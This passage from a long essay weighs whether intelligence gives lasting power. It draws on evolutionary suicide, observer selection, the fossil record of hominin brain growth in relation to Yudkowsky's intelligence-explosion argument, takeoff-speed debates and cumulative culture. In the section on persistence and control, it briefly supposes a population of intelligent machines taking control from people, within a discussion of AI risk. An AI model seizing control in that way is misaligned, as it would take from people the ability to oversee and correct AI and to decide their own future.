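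Traits other than intelligence can also help individuals while endangering their species, so the claim that only intelligence does this is too strong. Dornhaus calls the extreme result "evolutionary suicide" and suggests sabre-toothed cats as a possible case. Klotz himself describes them as so specialised in killing large prey that they could not cope when such prey became scarce. He could reply that the scarcity had an external cause, whereas people build their own weapons.

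An example from monkeys supports him better. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2020) describes long-tailed macaques on islands in Thailand that use stones to open shellfish, so efficiently that they have severely depleted them. As the remaining shellfish get smaller, the monkeys use smaller stones, and they may eventually abandon the technique. The invention undermines its own usefulness, but the monkeys are likely to lose a source of food rather than die out.

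Even a small risk that a species creates for itself could exceed all its natural risks combined. If mammal species last 1 to 10 million years on average, their natural risk of extinction is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per century. A technology that added a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century would reduce a species' expected survival to less than 100,000 years. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. That figure is a personal judgement and includes disasters that would leave some people alive.

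Humanity's chance of lasting depends as much on how long the danger continues as on how large it is. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 6 in every century, humans would have about one chance in 80 million of lasting another 10,000 years. If the danger lasted only two centuries and people then learned to control it, they would have a 69 per cent chance of surviving it, and could afterwards be safer than any species before them. Klotz expects intelligent species to create dangers faster than they learn to manage them. Human history so far fits that expectation, but it is a single, unfinished case.

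### How rare human-like intelligence is

Klotz also argues, more speculatively, that if intelligence were as robust as people assume, civilisations on other planets might have spread far enough for astronomers to notice them. Their apparent absence could mean that intelligent species usually destroy themselves, but it could equally mean that human-like intelligence hardly ever evolves.

The biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated this in 1995. Mayr estimated that perhaps 50 billion species had lived on Earth and that only one had developed the intelligence to build a civilisation, whereas eyes had evolved independently at least 40 times. Sagan replied that it was better to be smart than stupid, other things being equal, and that the fossil record showed an overall trend towards intelligence.

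The astronomer Charles Lineweaver rejected the trend in *Paleontological Tests* (2008). An elephant that traced its own ancestry would find noses getting longer, he argued, but this would not show that evolution generally favours trunks. He also treated isolated land masses as separate experiments. Australia, South America and Madagascar each spent tens of millions of years cut off from Africa, and none produced anything like a human. These cases count against the view that human-like intelligence is nearly inevitable, but three are too few to show that it is extremely rare. If each land mass had a 20 per cent chance of producing it, the chance that none would do so is still about half.

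Dornhaus distinguishes problem-solving from human-like intelligence. Learning, navigation and tool use have evolved in many lineages, including insects, so she would expect to find them wherever complex life exists. Human-like intelligence, which combines abstract thought, language, cooperation in large groups and culture, has appeared once. Whether one appearance makes it improbable depends on what counts as an attempt. If each of roughly ten million living species had a chance, the success rate is one in ten million. If the first species to succeed prevents others from following, there has been only one attempt, and it succeeded.

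Arold argues that the biological obstacles to human-like intelligence are too low to explain why it evolved only once. The human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain, and changing the activity of a single gene in mice gives them a primate-like increase in the cells that produce neurons. Other animals have evolved tool use, social learning and elaborate communication. He suggests that natural selection usually works against human-like intelligence because the social and emotional complexity it requires becomes harmful. Capuchin monkeys, for example, use tools and learn from one another, but they spend much of their time on unproductive social activities, and other capuchins are their main cause of death.

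This would explain the rarity, but chance is a simpler explanation and might be enough. Suppose human-like intelligence requires seven traits, each found in one species in ten. If the traits occur independently, only one species in ten million will have all seven, even though none is rare or harmful. Real traits are not independent, and Arold acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate the true odds. His evidence shows that the individual traits are fairly common, but not that selection acts against the combination.

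Even if selection usually worked against intelligence, it might do so only in the early stages, as may be the case for fruit flies bred for learning. The few species that got past those stages could still gain great power.

### What our own existence can show

Mayr counted one case of human-like intelligence evolving on Earth. The count had to be at least one, because without such intelligence nobody would have been there to make it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analyse this problem, called observer selection, in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

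Suppose two universes each have a billion planets with life. Human-like intelligence evolves on 100 million of them in the first universe and on only one in the second. In both, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. On this reasoning, we cannot tell which universe we are in from the fact that intelligence evolved on our planet.

If evolution produced human intelligence only through extraordinary luck on one planet among very many, its success on Earth is poor evidence that producing intelligence is manageable. This possibility weakens one of Chalmers's arguments for human-level AI, that people should be able to achieve faster what evolution achieved without foresight. The same problem affects the human survival record, because no one would be left to examine it if humans had died out.

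Observer selection does not affect evidence from other lineages in the same way. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. People could have existed even if octopuses had never become good at solving problems, so the octopuses' ability is evidence that problem-solving evolves fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. It does not show how hard it was for nervous systems to evolve, or how hard the last step to human-like intelligence was.

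Philosophers also disagree about the reasoning in the two-universe example. The self-indication assumption holds that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If both universes were equally likely at first and their civilisations were the same size, this principle would favour the first by 100 million to one. Opponents object that it would make people almost certain they live in a crowded universe without any astronomical evidence.

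In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used observer selection to explain why humans appeared so late. Life began early in Earth's history, but humans arrived when most of the planet's habitable lifetime, which the Sun limits, had already passed. Carter inferred that intelligent observers normally take far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so on the few planets where they do evolve, they tend to appear late. In the "hard steps" model that developed from this idea, evolution had to pass through several very improbable stages.

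Daniel Mills and his colleagues challenged the model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They argue that humans could not have lived on the early Earth, partly because its atmosphere had too little oxygen, and that evolution may have proceeded fairly predictably as conditions allowed. Steps that seem unique may also have happened more than once. Other lineages that took them could have died out without leaving a trace, or the first lineage to succeed could have prevented others from taking the same step. This is a plausible alternative to Carter's account, but the history of one planet may not be enough to decide between them.

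### Persistence and control

A lineage can persist without controlling its environment, and the power claim is about control. Horseshoe crabs and sharks are both very old lineages whose future now depends heavily on human decisions. Horseshoe crabs have persisted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, but people collect them for bait and use their blood to test medicines for contamination, and one of the four species is endangered. Sharks survived at least four mass extinctions, but in 2021 Nathan Pacoureau and his co-workers estimated that the number of oceanic sharks and rays had fallen by 71 per cent since 1970, mainly because of fishing.

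An agent can also have great control for only a short time. If people destroyed themselves in a nuclear war next century, *Homo sapiens* would not have lasted long, but it would still have decided the fate of many other species. Klotz's argument about self-made threats depends on such power, since a species that could do little to its environment could not endanger itself in the ways he describes.

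He himself concludes that people should be cautious about building artificial general intelligence. He wants developers to show that the risks are manageable instead of expecting critics to show that they are not. He thinks that even a system with exactly the goals its designers intended could cause a catastrophe, because its actions might have consequences it could not foresee. He also argues that if such systems could be conscious, their creators would have duties to them much like those of parents to children.

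Even if Klotz is right to doubt that intelligence helps lineages last, AI could still be powerful. If a population of intelligent machines took control from people and then destroyed itself within a thousand years by mismanaging its own technology, that would support Klotz's doubts, but people would already have lost control of their future.

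## What the growth of the human brain shows

The earliest human ancestors after the split from chimpanzees had brains slightly smaller than a chimpanzee's. Evolution turned those apes into people within about seven million years. No other process has raised minds from the ape level to the human level, so the speed of evolution might indicate how hard intelligence is to improve. Supporters of the growth claim see no sign in the fossils that improvement became harder along the way. Critics reply that evolution was mostly selecting for other things, and that a skull shows a brain's size but not its abilities.

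### Yudkowsky's inference

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the supporters' argument from the hominins, the group that consists of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees:

1. For several million years, natural selection steadily favoured more intelligent hominins.
2. Later improvements did not take much longer than earlier ones. By his figures, evolution needed 3.2 million years to get from the small-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*.
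3. Intelligence was therefore not becoming much harder to improve as it approached the human level.
4. A machine that improved itself would add its own growing effort, so its progress should accelerate.

The fourth step depends on the exact relationship between selection and intelligence. Evolution improved brains from outside. The table shows what would happen under three possible relationships if a mind instead improved itself at a pace proportional to its intelligence. The exponent p is the one from the toy model.

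| Intelligence rises in proportion to | p | Growth once the mind improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of total past selection | 0 | Linear |
| Total past selection | 1 | Exponential |
| The square of total past selection | 1.5 | Hyperbolic |

Yudkowsky thinks the hominin record looks linear or somewhat better than linear, which would put p at 1 or above. He would therefore be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*.

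Yudkowsky also argues from energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation improved its wiring so that it could do the same work with 19 per cent, and further thinking brought little benefit, selection would have favoured a smaller brain. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable. But brains could also have grown because energy became easier to obtain, through richer food or help with children, even if the benefit of each extra gram stayed the same.

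If later improvements had been much harder than early ones, Yudkowsky would also expect other species to have nearly caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has far better poison than all the others. But humans did have close competitors among other hominins. Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, had brains as large as ours.

Observer selection is less of a problem for this argument than for arguments that rely only on the fact that intelligence evolved. According to the hard-steps model, if all the very improbable steps occurred on a planet, they should be spread fairly evenly over its history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* are probably too short to contain one. Yudkowsky concludes that this period was about as easy for evolution as it looks.

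### The fossil record

Researchers estimate the size of an extinct hominin's brain from the space inside its skull. In the table, the earliest and the largest average volumes come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and most of the others from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

| Hominin | When it lived | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
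| Earliest hominins | about 7 million years ago | about 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | about 4 to 2 million years ago | about 450 ml |
| *Homo erectus* | from about 2 million years ago | roughly 600 to 1,200 ml |
| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 465 to 610 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | about 430 ml |
| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 years ago | about 1,350 to 1,500 ml |
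| *Homo sapiens* | late Old Stone Age | 1,499 ml on average |

Hominin brain volume rose about fourfold in seven million years, mostly in the last two million, though not in every species. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall from an Indonesian island, made sophisticated tools with a brain no larger than that of *Australopithecus*. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* estimates that brain mass fell on 10 of 70 branches of the primate family tree, each time together with body mass.

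The growth of the body during human evolution can explain only a small part of the increase in brain size, although *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* suggests that larger brains may reflect larger bodies rather than greater intelligence. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) estimate that the brains of *Australopithecus* and its close relatives were about twice the size expected for their bodies, and that those of *Homo sapiens* are more than five times the expected size. Relative brain size therefore rose at least 2.5-fold while brain volume tripled.

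### Gradual growth or sudden jumps

Some researchers think hominin brains grew gradually, while others think they grew in short bursts separated by long periods without change. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 specimens from the past seven million years. They separated each species' average from the differences among its members. This let them test whether later species had larger brains for their body size than earlier ones, and whether later members of a species had larger brains than earlier members.

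Only the second effect was statistically significant. Relative brain size did not jump when a new species appeared, so growth within species accounts for the overall increase. The data have large gaps, since 184 specimens had no body weight of their own and some could be assigned to more than one species. The team therefore repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible weights, dates, species assignments and family trees, and the result held.

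Brains also grew faster in later species than in early ones such as *Australopithecus africanus*, and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* had already found, by comparing species, that brain growth relative to body mass accelerated.

Acceleration fits the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, but Püschel and colleagues dispute the first, that there was a single constant selection pressure. They conclude that selection for larger brains varied in strength between species and periods. Brains may have grown faster because selection became stronger, even if improving them was no easier than before.

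The record looks less smooth in other analyses. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen studies and treated the ancestors of modern humans as one broad lineage. Brain size changed little between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also describes long periods without growth and argues that gradual processes within species would have produced a smoother pattern.

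Pooling different species can create false steps, for instance when a large-brained species replaces a small-brained one. Püschel and colleagues' method avoids this problem, so it better tests whether growth happened within species. In both analyses, growth continued until fairly recently, and neither shows the long final slowdown that steeply diminishing returns might have produced.

### The end of growth and a possible decline

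Human brains have not kept growing since the late Old Stone Age. Yudkowsky accepts that selection has probably not strongly favoured larger brains in recent evolutionary history. He doubts that difficult births fully explain why growth stopped, because some people with unusually large heads were born without endangering their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He allows that the benefits of a larger brain may have levelled off.

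A critic could take this as evidence of diminishing returns at the human level. But selection favors intelligence only if it leads to more surviving offspring. Yudkowsky points out that the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann had only one child. The benefit to fitness could level off long before intelligence reached any limit.

Human brains may even have become smaller. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) looked for changes in the trend of brain size across 987 skulls and dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago, when complex societies were spreading. They suggested that people who could rely on a group's knowledge needed less brain tissue of their own.

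Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed in 2022 that human brains shrank 3,000 years ago. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, they objected that more than half of the skulls in the data came from the last 100 years of a 9.8-million-year period. That leaves few skulls with which to establish whether brains shrank 3,000 years ago. DeSilva (2023) replied that earlier studies had reported an average decrease of 8.5 per cent. This is evidence that modern brains are smaller than those of the last ice age, but it does not show when they shrank.

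Even a real decrease in brain size would not necessarily mean that people became less intelligent. As Yudkowsky notes, more efficient brains could do the same work with less tissue. People have also developed modern science and computers since the supposed decline began, although accumulated culture may explain this better than the abilities of individual brains.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated these numbers by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. They found that the human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. Among primates, a brain with twice as many neurons weighs about twice as much, while among rodents brain weight rises faster than the number of neurons.

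If hominins followed the primate rule, tripling the volume of the brain roughly tripled both its number of neurons and its energy use. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compare this with artificial neural networks, which usually perform better when engineers add more connections. Supporters can argue that evolution got from ape to human largely by adding more of the same components, and that engineers can add components much faster.

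The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence against the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. But he attributes most of the difference in intelligence to better wiring rather than size. Selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so he would expect evolution to have produced humans sooner if a larger ape brain had been enough. Neuron counts do not measure wiring, so although Herculano-Houzel's finding shows that humans did not need an unusual density of neurons, it does not show how much of their intelligence came from having more of them.

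Relative brain size is no more reliable a guide to cognitive ability. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that gorillas have greater cognitive ability than capuchin monkeys, even though capuchins have larger brains for their body size.

### The slowdown hypothesis

In *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, Plebe and Perconti (2012) argue that research on the mind tends to slow down as it advances, because explaining one ability turns out to depend on explaining several others. For example, the 1959 discovery of how certain cells in the visual cortex respond to images looked like a first step towards human-like machine vision. Later research showed that this part of the cortex handles only a small and relatively simple part of vision. Researchers learned more about many separate questions, but their findings did not add up to a general account of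 intelligence.

In a reply printed after the chapter, Yudkowsky objected that such a slowdown contradicts evolutionary history. Evolution took far longer to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus* than from *Australopithecus* to humans. His objection misses the part of the argument about how well researchers understand the mind, because evolution improved brains without any understanding of them.

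The same difference reveals a weakness in the slowdown hypothesis. Machine learning resembles evolution in that developers can train a better system without being able to explain how it works. In 2012, Plebe and Perconti wrote that no artificial system had designed a new algorithm and that no model of language had matched the achievement of a small network from 1990. Language models have since overturned the second claim, though neuroscientists still cannot explain how the brain produces language. The first claim also looks much weaker now that AI systems write most of Anthropic's code. The slowdown hypothesis may well be right about neuroscience, but AI has advanced without a matching advance in that field.

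### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raises a different problem in his post *Takeoff speeds*, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that chimpanzee evolution does not mainly select for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, since a chimpanzee's daily life hardly depends on the abilities that give humans their enormous advantage. Chimpanzees may therefore be bad at science because there was little selection for scientific ability, rather than because that ability is hard to evolve.

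At some point in human evolution, these neglected abilities began to affect survival, and selection improved them quickly. Similarly, if engineers spend thirty years making a car more fuel-efficient and then one year making it faster, its top speed may jump in that year because nobody had worked on it before. We could learn little from that jump about a car whose engineers had worked on speed from the beginning.

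On this view, AI developers resemble the second group of engineers. They have always wanted useful systems, so they should not suddenly discover large gains in ability that they had neglected. *Changing selection pressures argument* gives this as a reason to expect continuous AI progress, without a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* adds that culture may bring an animal little immediate benefit, so evolution can fail to select for changes that would be valuable later. People, however, can pursue a change because they expect it to be useful.

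The argument is a good reason not to treat the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a typical result of a small improvement. It is less convincing as a prediction that AI will never jump, because developers can also develop an important ability late. For example, Epoch AI attributed the recent acceleration to reasoning models, which came from a new way of training. Continuous progress can also be fast. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even Christiano's version is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

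### Why brain volume gives no rate of return

We would have to divide each gain in intelligence by the amount of selection that produced it to know whether intelligence became harder to improve, but we can't measure either from fossils. Suppose brains grew by 300 ml in each of two successive million-year periods. The table uses invented units for selection and intelligence to show three cases that all fit the same fossils.

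| What happened | Selection in the two periods | Intelligence gained in the two periods | Gain per unit of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 10, then 10 | 5, then 5 | Stays at 0.5 |
| Selection became stronger | 10, then 40 | 5, then 5 | Falls from 0.5 to 0.125 |
| Each millilitre became more useful | 10, then 10 | 5, then 15 | Rises from 0.5 to 1.5 |

Yudkowsky recognises that selection for intelligence probably increased, since hominins who did more with their brains would also have competed more with them. But he argues from genetics that returns cannot have fallen very far, because brain evolution would almost have stopped if the benefits had become tiny. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread, where N is the population size. In a population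 of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance is 0.6 per cent and the time about 220,000 years.

This sets a lower limit on how much successful mutations raised fitness, not on how much they raised intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if hominins preferred the cleverest mates, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest could have had many more children. The limit also applies to the size of each improvement, not to how often improvements arose. If useful mutations became rarer, as new ideas do in Thorstad's account of research, stronger selection could have hidden the change.

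Even the speed at which hominin brains grew is a poor guide to how hard they were to improve. Gingerich estimates that hominin brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about as much as biologists observe in living species. If one standard deviation is about 10 per cent of brain volume, changes of that size, all in the same direction, would have tripled the volume in about 75 generations, or less than 2,000 years. No population could keep this up, because it would run out of genetic variation. The real increase took more than a thousand times as long, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. The pace of growth may have depended more on how consistently selection favoured larger brains than on how hard it was to improve them.

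Selection may not have favoured larger brains directly. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe a mathematical model that reproduces many features of brain and body growth in six hominin species. In the model, selection acts on fertility, and larger brains evolve as a by-product because development links brain size to fertility. The model makes strong simplifying assumptions, such as that females reproduce without males and that the chance of survival is the same at every age. But if it is roughly right, the growth of the brain is not evidence that selection favoured intelligence.

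Yudkowsky says that genetic research might one day reveal how strong selection was in the human past. That would supply one of the missing quantities, but researchers would still need a way to measure how much more intelligent *Homo erectus* was than *Australopithecus*.

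## Individual brains or accumulated culture

Human brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone farmed or wrote, so brain growth cannot explain why human power has increased so much in the last 10,000 years. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) credit cumulative culture instead. They accept that people may be cleverer than other animals, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in any single human habitat.

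If they are right, the first step of Bostrom's comparison with gorillas is in doubt, and a machine with a better mind would not automatically have the same advantage over people. The dispute is partly about words, since Klotz, for example, counts cultural learning as a component of general intelligence. But there is also the factual question of how much a population gains from cleverer members and how much from better ways of sharing what they know.

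### Explorers who starved where others lived well

King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, has average winter temperatures between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik, the Inuit who live there, survived with tailored caribou-skin clothes, snow houses, lamps that burned seal fat, and harpoons for catching seals at their breathing holes. They had no suitable wood for long bows, so they made short bows from driftwood, horn and antler, and lashed sinew along the backs to keep them from breaking.

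In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island. Boyd and colleagues call his expedition the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with food for three years and a large library. Everyone died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothes, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. He went on to complete the Northwest Passage.

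Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik and about two years to work out how to survive, so their deaths are good evidence that intelligence cannot quickly replace local knowledge. The comparison with Amundsen is less exact because about a hundred of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned the ships, whereas Amundsen had only six companions. Land that fed small, scattered groups of expert hunters might not have fed a hundred extra people in one place, however much they knew.

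Another case avoids this problem because the people involved already knew the Arctic. In the 1820s, an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland killed many of the older, most knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years, the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered these tools but could not remake them. When Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately and their population grew.

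### Tasmania and the number of minds

Joseph Henrich used Tasmania to argue in 2004 that a population can lose technology simply by being too small. Rising seas had cut the island off from mainland Australia, and its toolkit seemed to become simpler afterwards. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or insight, and these become the models for the next generation. A larger population produces more of these lucky copies:

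change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. A skill survives only if N is large enough to make the result positive. That takes about 83 learners if α is 5 times β, about 1,700 if it is 8 times β, and about 12,400 if it is 10 times β. An isolated population of 4,000 would therefore keep the two easier skills and gradually lose the hardest.

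The archaeological evidence for this decline is weak. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but were making stone tools, clothes and canoes, which are more complex. People can also abandon a tool because they no longer need it. The Polar Inuit are a better example of harmful loss, since they took up their old tools again as soon as they could.

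Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the effect of population more systematically in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups at the time of early European contact. The groups shared a cultural origin and fished in similar waters, which ruled out some other explanations. Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool and the parts in each. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

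Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, averaging 3.2 parts each, while Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, averaging 6.6 parts. Hawaii's population was 250 times as large, but it had only about five and a half times as many kinds of tools.

Ten groups are a small sample, and results from elsewhere conflict. In 40 small-scale farming and herding societies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of tool parts. However, *Tool use as adaptation* suggests that among hunter-gatherers in North America, the risk of running out of food explains toolkits better than population size does. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact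 Complexity* reaches a similar conclusion about hunter-gatherers and also disputes the reading of the Pacific data. The direction of cause is uncertain too, since better fishing gear can feed more people.

Contact between groups may matter as much as their size. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that hunter-gatherers' habit of moving between camps and cooperating with people outside their family created the networks in which human culture developed. A small band could then draw on the discoveries of many other bands.

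### Apes and two-year-olds

Young children should outperform apes on all kinds of mental task if humans are simply more intelligent, but the gap should be largest on social tasks if humans are mainly better at learning from one another. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. Pika and colleagues later adapted the tasks for ravens.

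| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Tracking a reward after it moves out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Tracking a reward when its container changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Inferring from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
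| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to ask for a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Recognising what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, but children did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities.

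The equality on physical tasks depends heavily on the stick task, which consisted of a single trial. Without it, the children would average 80 per cent on the cause-and-effect tasks and the chimpanzees 63 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The social result is less fragile, because the children would still lead by about 20 percentage points without the demonstration task, where the gap was largest.

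A human ran all the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no significant effect of whether the partner was a human or an ape, and that the children were shyer than the apes. The age difference is a harder problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half, an age when physical reasoning still has a long way to develop. Since children grow up among people, the experiment cannot separate the effects of culture on that later development from those of a maturing brain.

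Young children are also better at copying than at improving. The ability to produce cumulative culture may be uniquely human, but *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that children did not build on one another's work in a construction task. Cumulative culture therefore requires both good copying and somebody to introduce improvements.

### Improvement without understanding

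Boyd and colleagues argue that people often improve a technology without knowing why it works. In 1824, the Greenland hunter Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, imitating the rudders of European ships, to keep the kayak on course while he aimed a gun. The plate was noisy and tended to come off. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where they turned out to keep a kayak steady. Hunters refined them over the next 50 years.

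Researchers reproduced this kind of process in 2019 with French university students and a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, and participants could slide a weight along each one to make the wheel faster. The students formed 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, and each one after the first in a chain was shown the previous student's last two settings and their results. From the first student in a chain to the fifth, the average speed on the last attempt rose enough to cut the time down the track from about 29 seconds to about 25. The best possible time was about 23 seconds. Each student also saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved.

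In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, but their wheels did not improve faster. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Those who received a theory about one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, probably because they experimented less widely.

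The experiment shows that improvement is possible without better understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is useless. The students' guesses were not random. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions another study with the same wheel in which understanding did help, and *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a continuing dispute over how to interpret the different versions of the experiment. In a basket-making experiment reported in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people seemed to rely on causal reasoning to plan a first basket and improve later ones. Understanding probably matters most when conditions change. Someone who copied a technique without knowing why it worked may not know how to adapt it when the usual materials run out, as *Shared intentionality,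 reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out.

The wheel experiment also did not test whether one student with 25 attempts could have done as well as a chain of five. In the paper-plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, chains in which each person learned from one predecessor improved about as much as people who practised alone. When people could learn from two or four predecessors, their planes did not improve, perhaps because the learners had too much to remember. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, lists other experiments in which larger or partly connected groups did help, but more sources of information are useful only if learners can pick out the good ones.

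### Bees and chimpanzees that learned what they could not invent

In 2011, Boyd and colleagues wrote that there was no convincing case of animals gradually building up complex behaviour that no individual could learn alone. Two studies in 2024 came closer to finding such a case. In one, Alice Bridges and her co-workers gave bumblebees a box that opened only if they pushed one tab aside and then another. Bees without a trained bee to learn from failed to open it. The researchers could train a bee only by temporarily rewarding the first step, which normally brought no food. But a third of the untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a trained bee without that extra reward.

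Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in total, a puzzle box and everything they needed to get peanuts out of it. None succeeded in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the solution.

Both studies show that animals can learn from others something they had failed to discover themselves. But people supplied the invention each time, and neither species improved it. Humans may differ from other animals more in their ability to keep adding to what they copy than in their ability to copy what they could not invent.

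### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), gives individual reasoning a larger role. Animals and plants need many generations to evolve new defences such as speed, armour or poison, but humans can invent a new trap within one lifetime. Pinker describes Yanomamö hunters in South America who filled an armadillo's burrow with smoke but could not reach the animal. They pushed a knotted vine into the burrow, twirled it, and listened for the knot to work out where to dig. They had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

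Pinker argues that reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Someone who teaches fishing loses nothing by it, unlike someone who gives away a fish, so language multiplies the benefit of every discovery. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind.

Boyd and colleagues object that easy copying does not by itself make a population better off. Suppose a useful technique is worth 10 points and learning it alone takes 4 points of effort, so an individual learner gains 6. An imitator copies a random member of the previous generation with no effort. In one generation in ten, the environment changes and every old technique becomes useless.

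| Share of imitators | Learner's gain | Imitator's gain | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 50% | 6 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Imitators do better at first, so they spread. As they become more common, they more often copy outdated techniques from one another. They stop spreading when they do no better than learners, and the population is then no better off than it was without imitation.

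Culture raises the average only if it also improves the stock of knowledge. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways this can happen. People can learn for themselves when it is easy and copy when it is hard, they can make small improvements to what they inherit, and they can copy whoever is most successful. Copying the successful requires little understanding. An archer who copies one neighbour's bow and another's sinew lashing may get a better weapon than either neighbour's without inventing anything.

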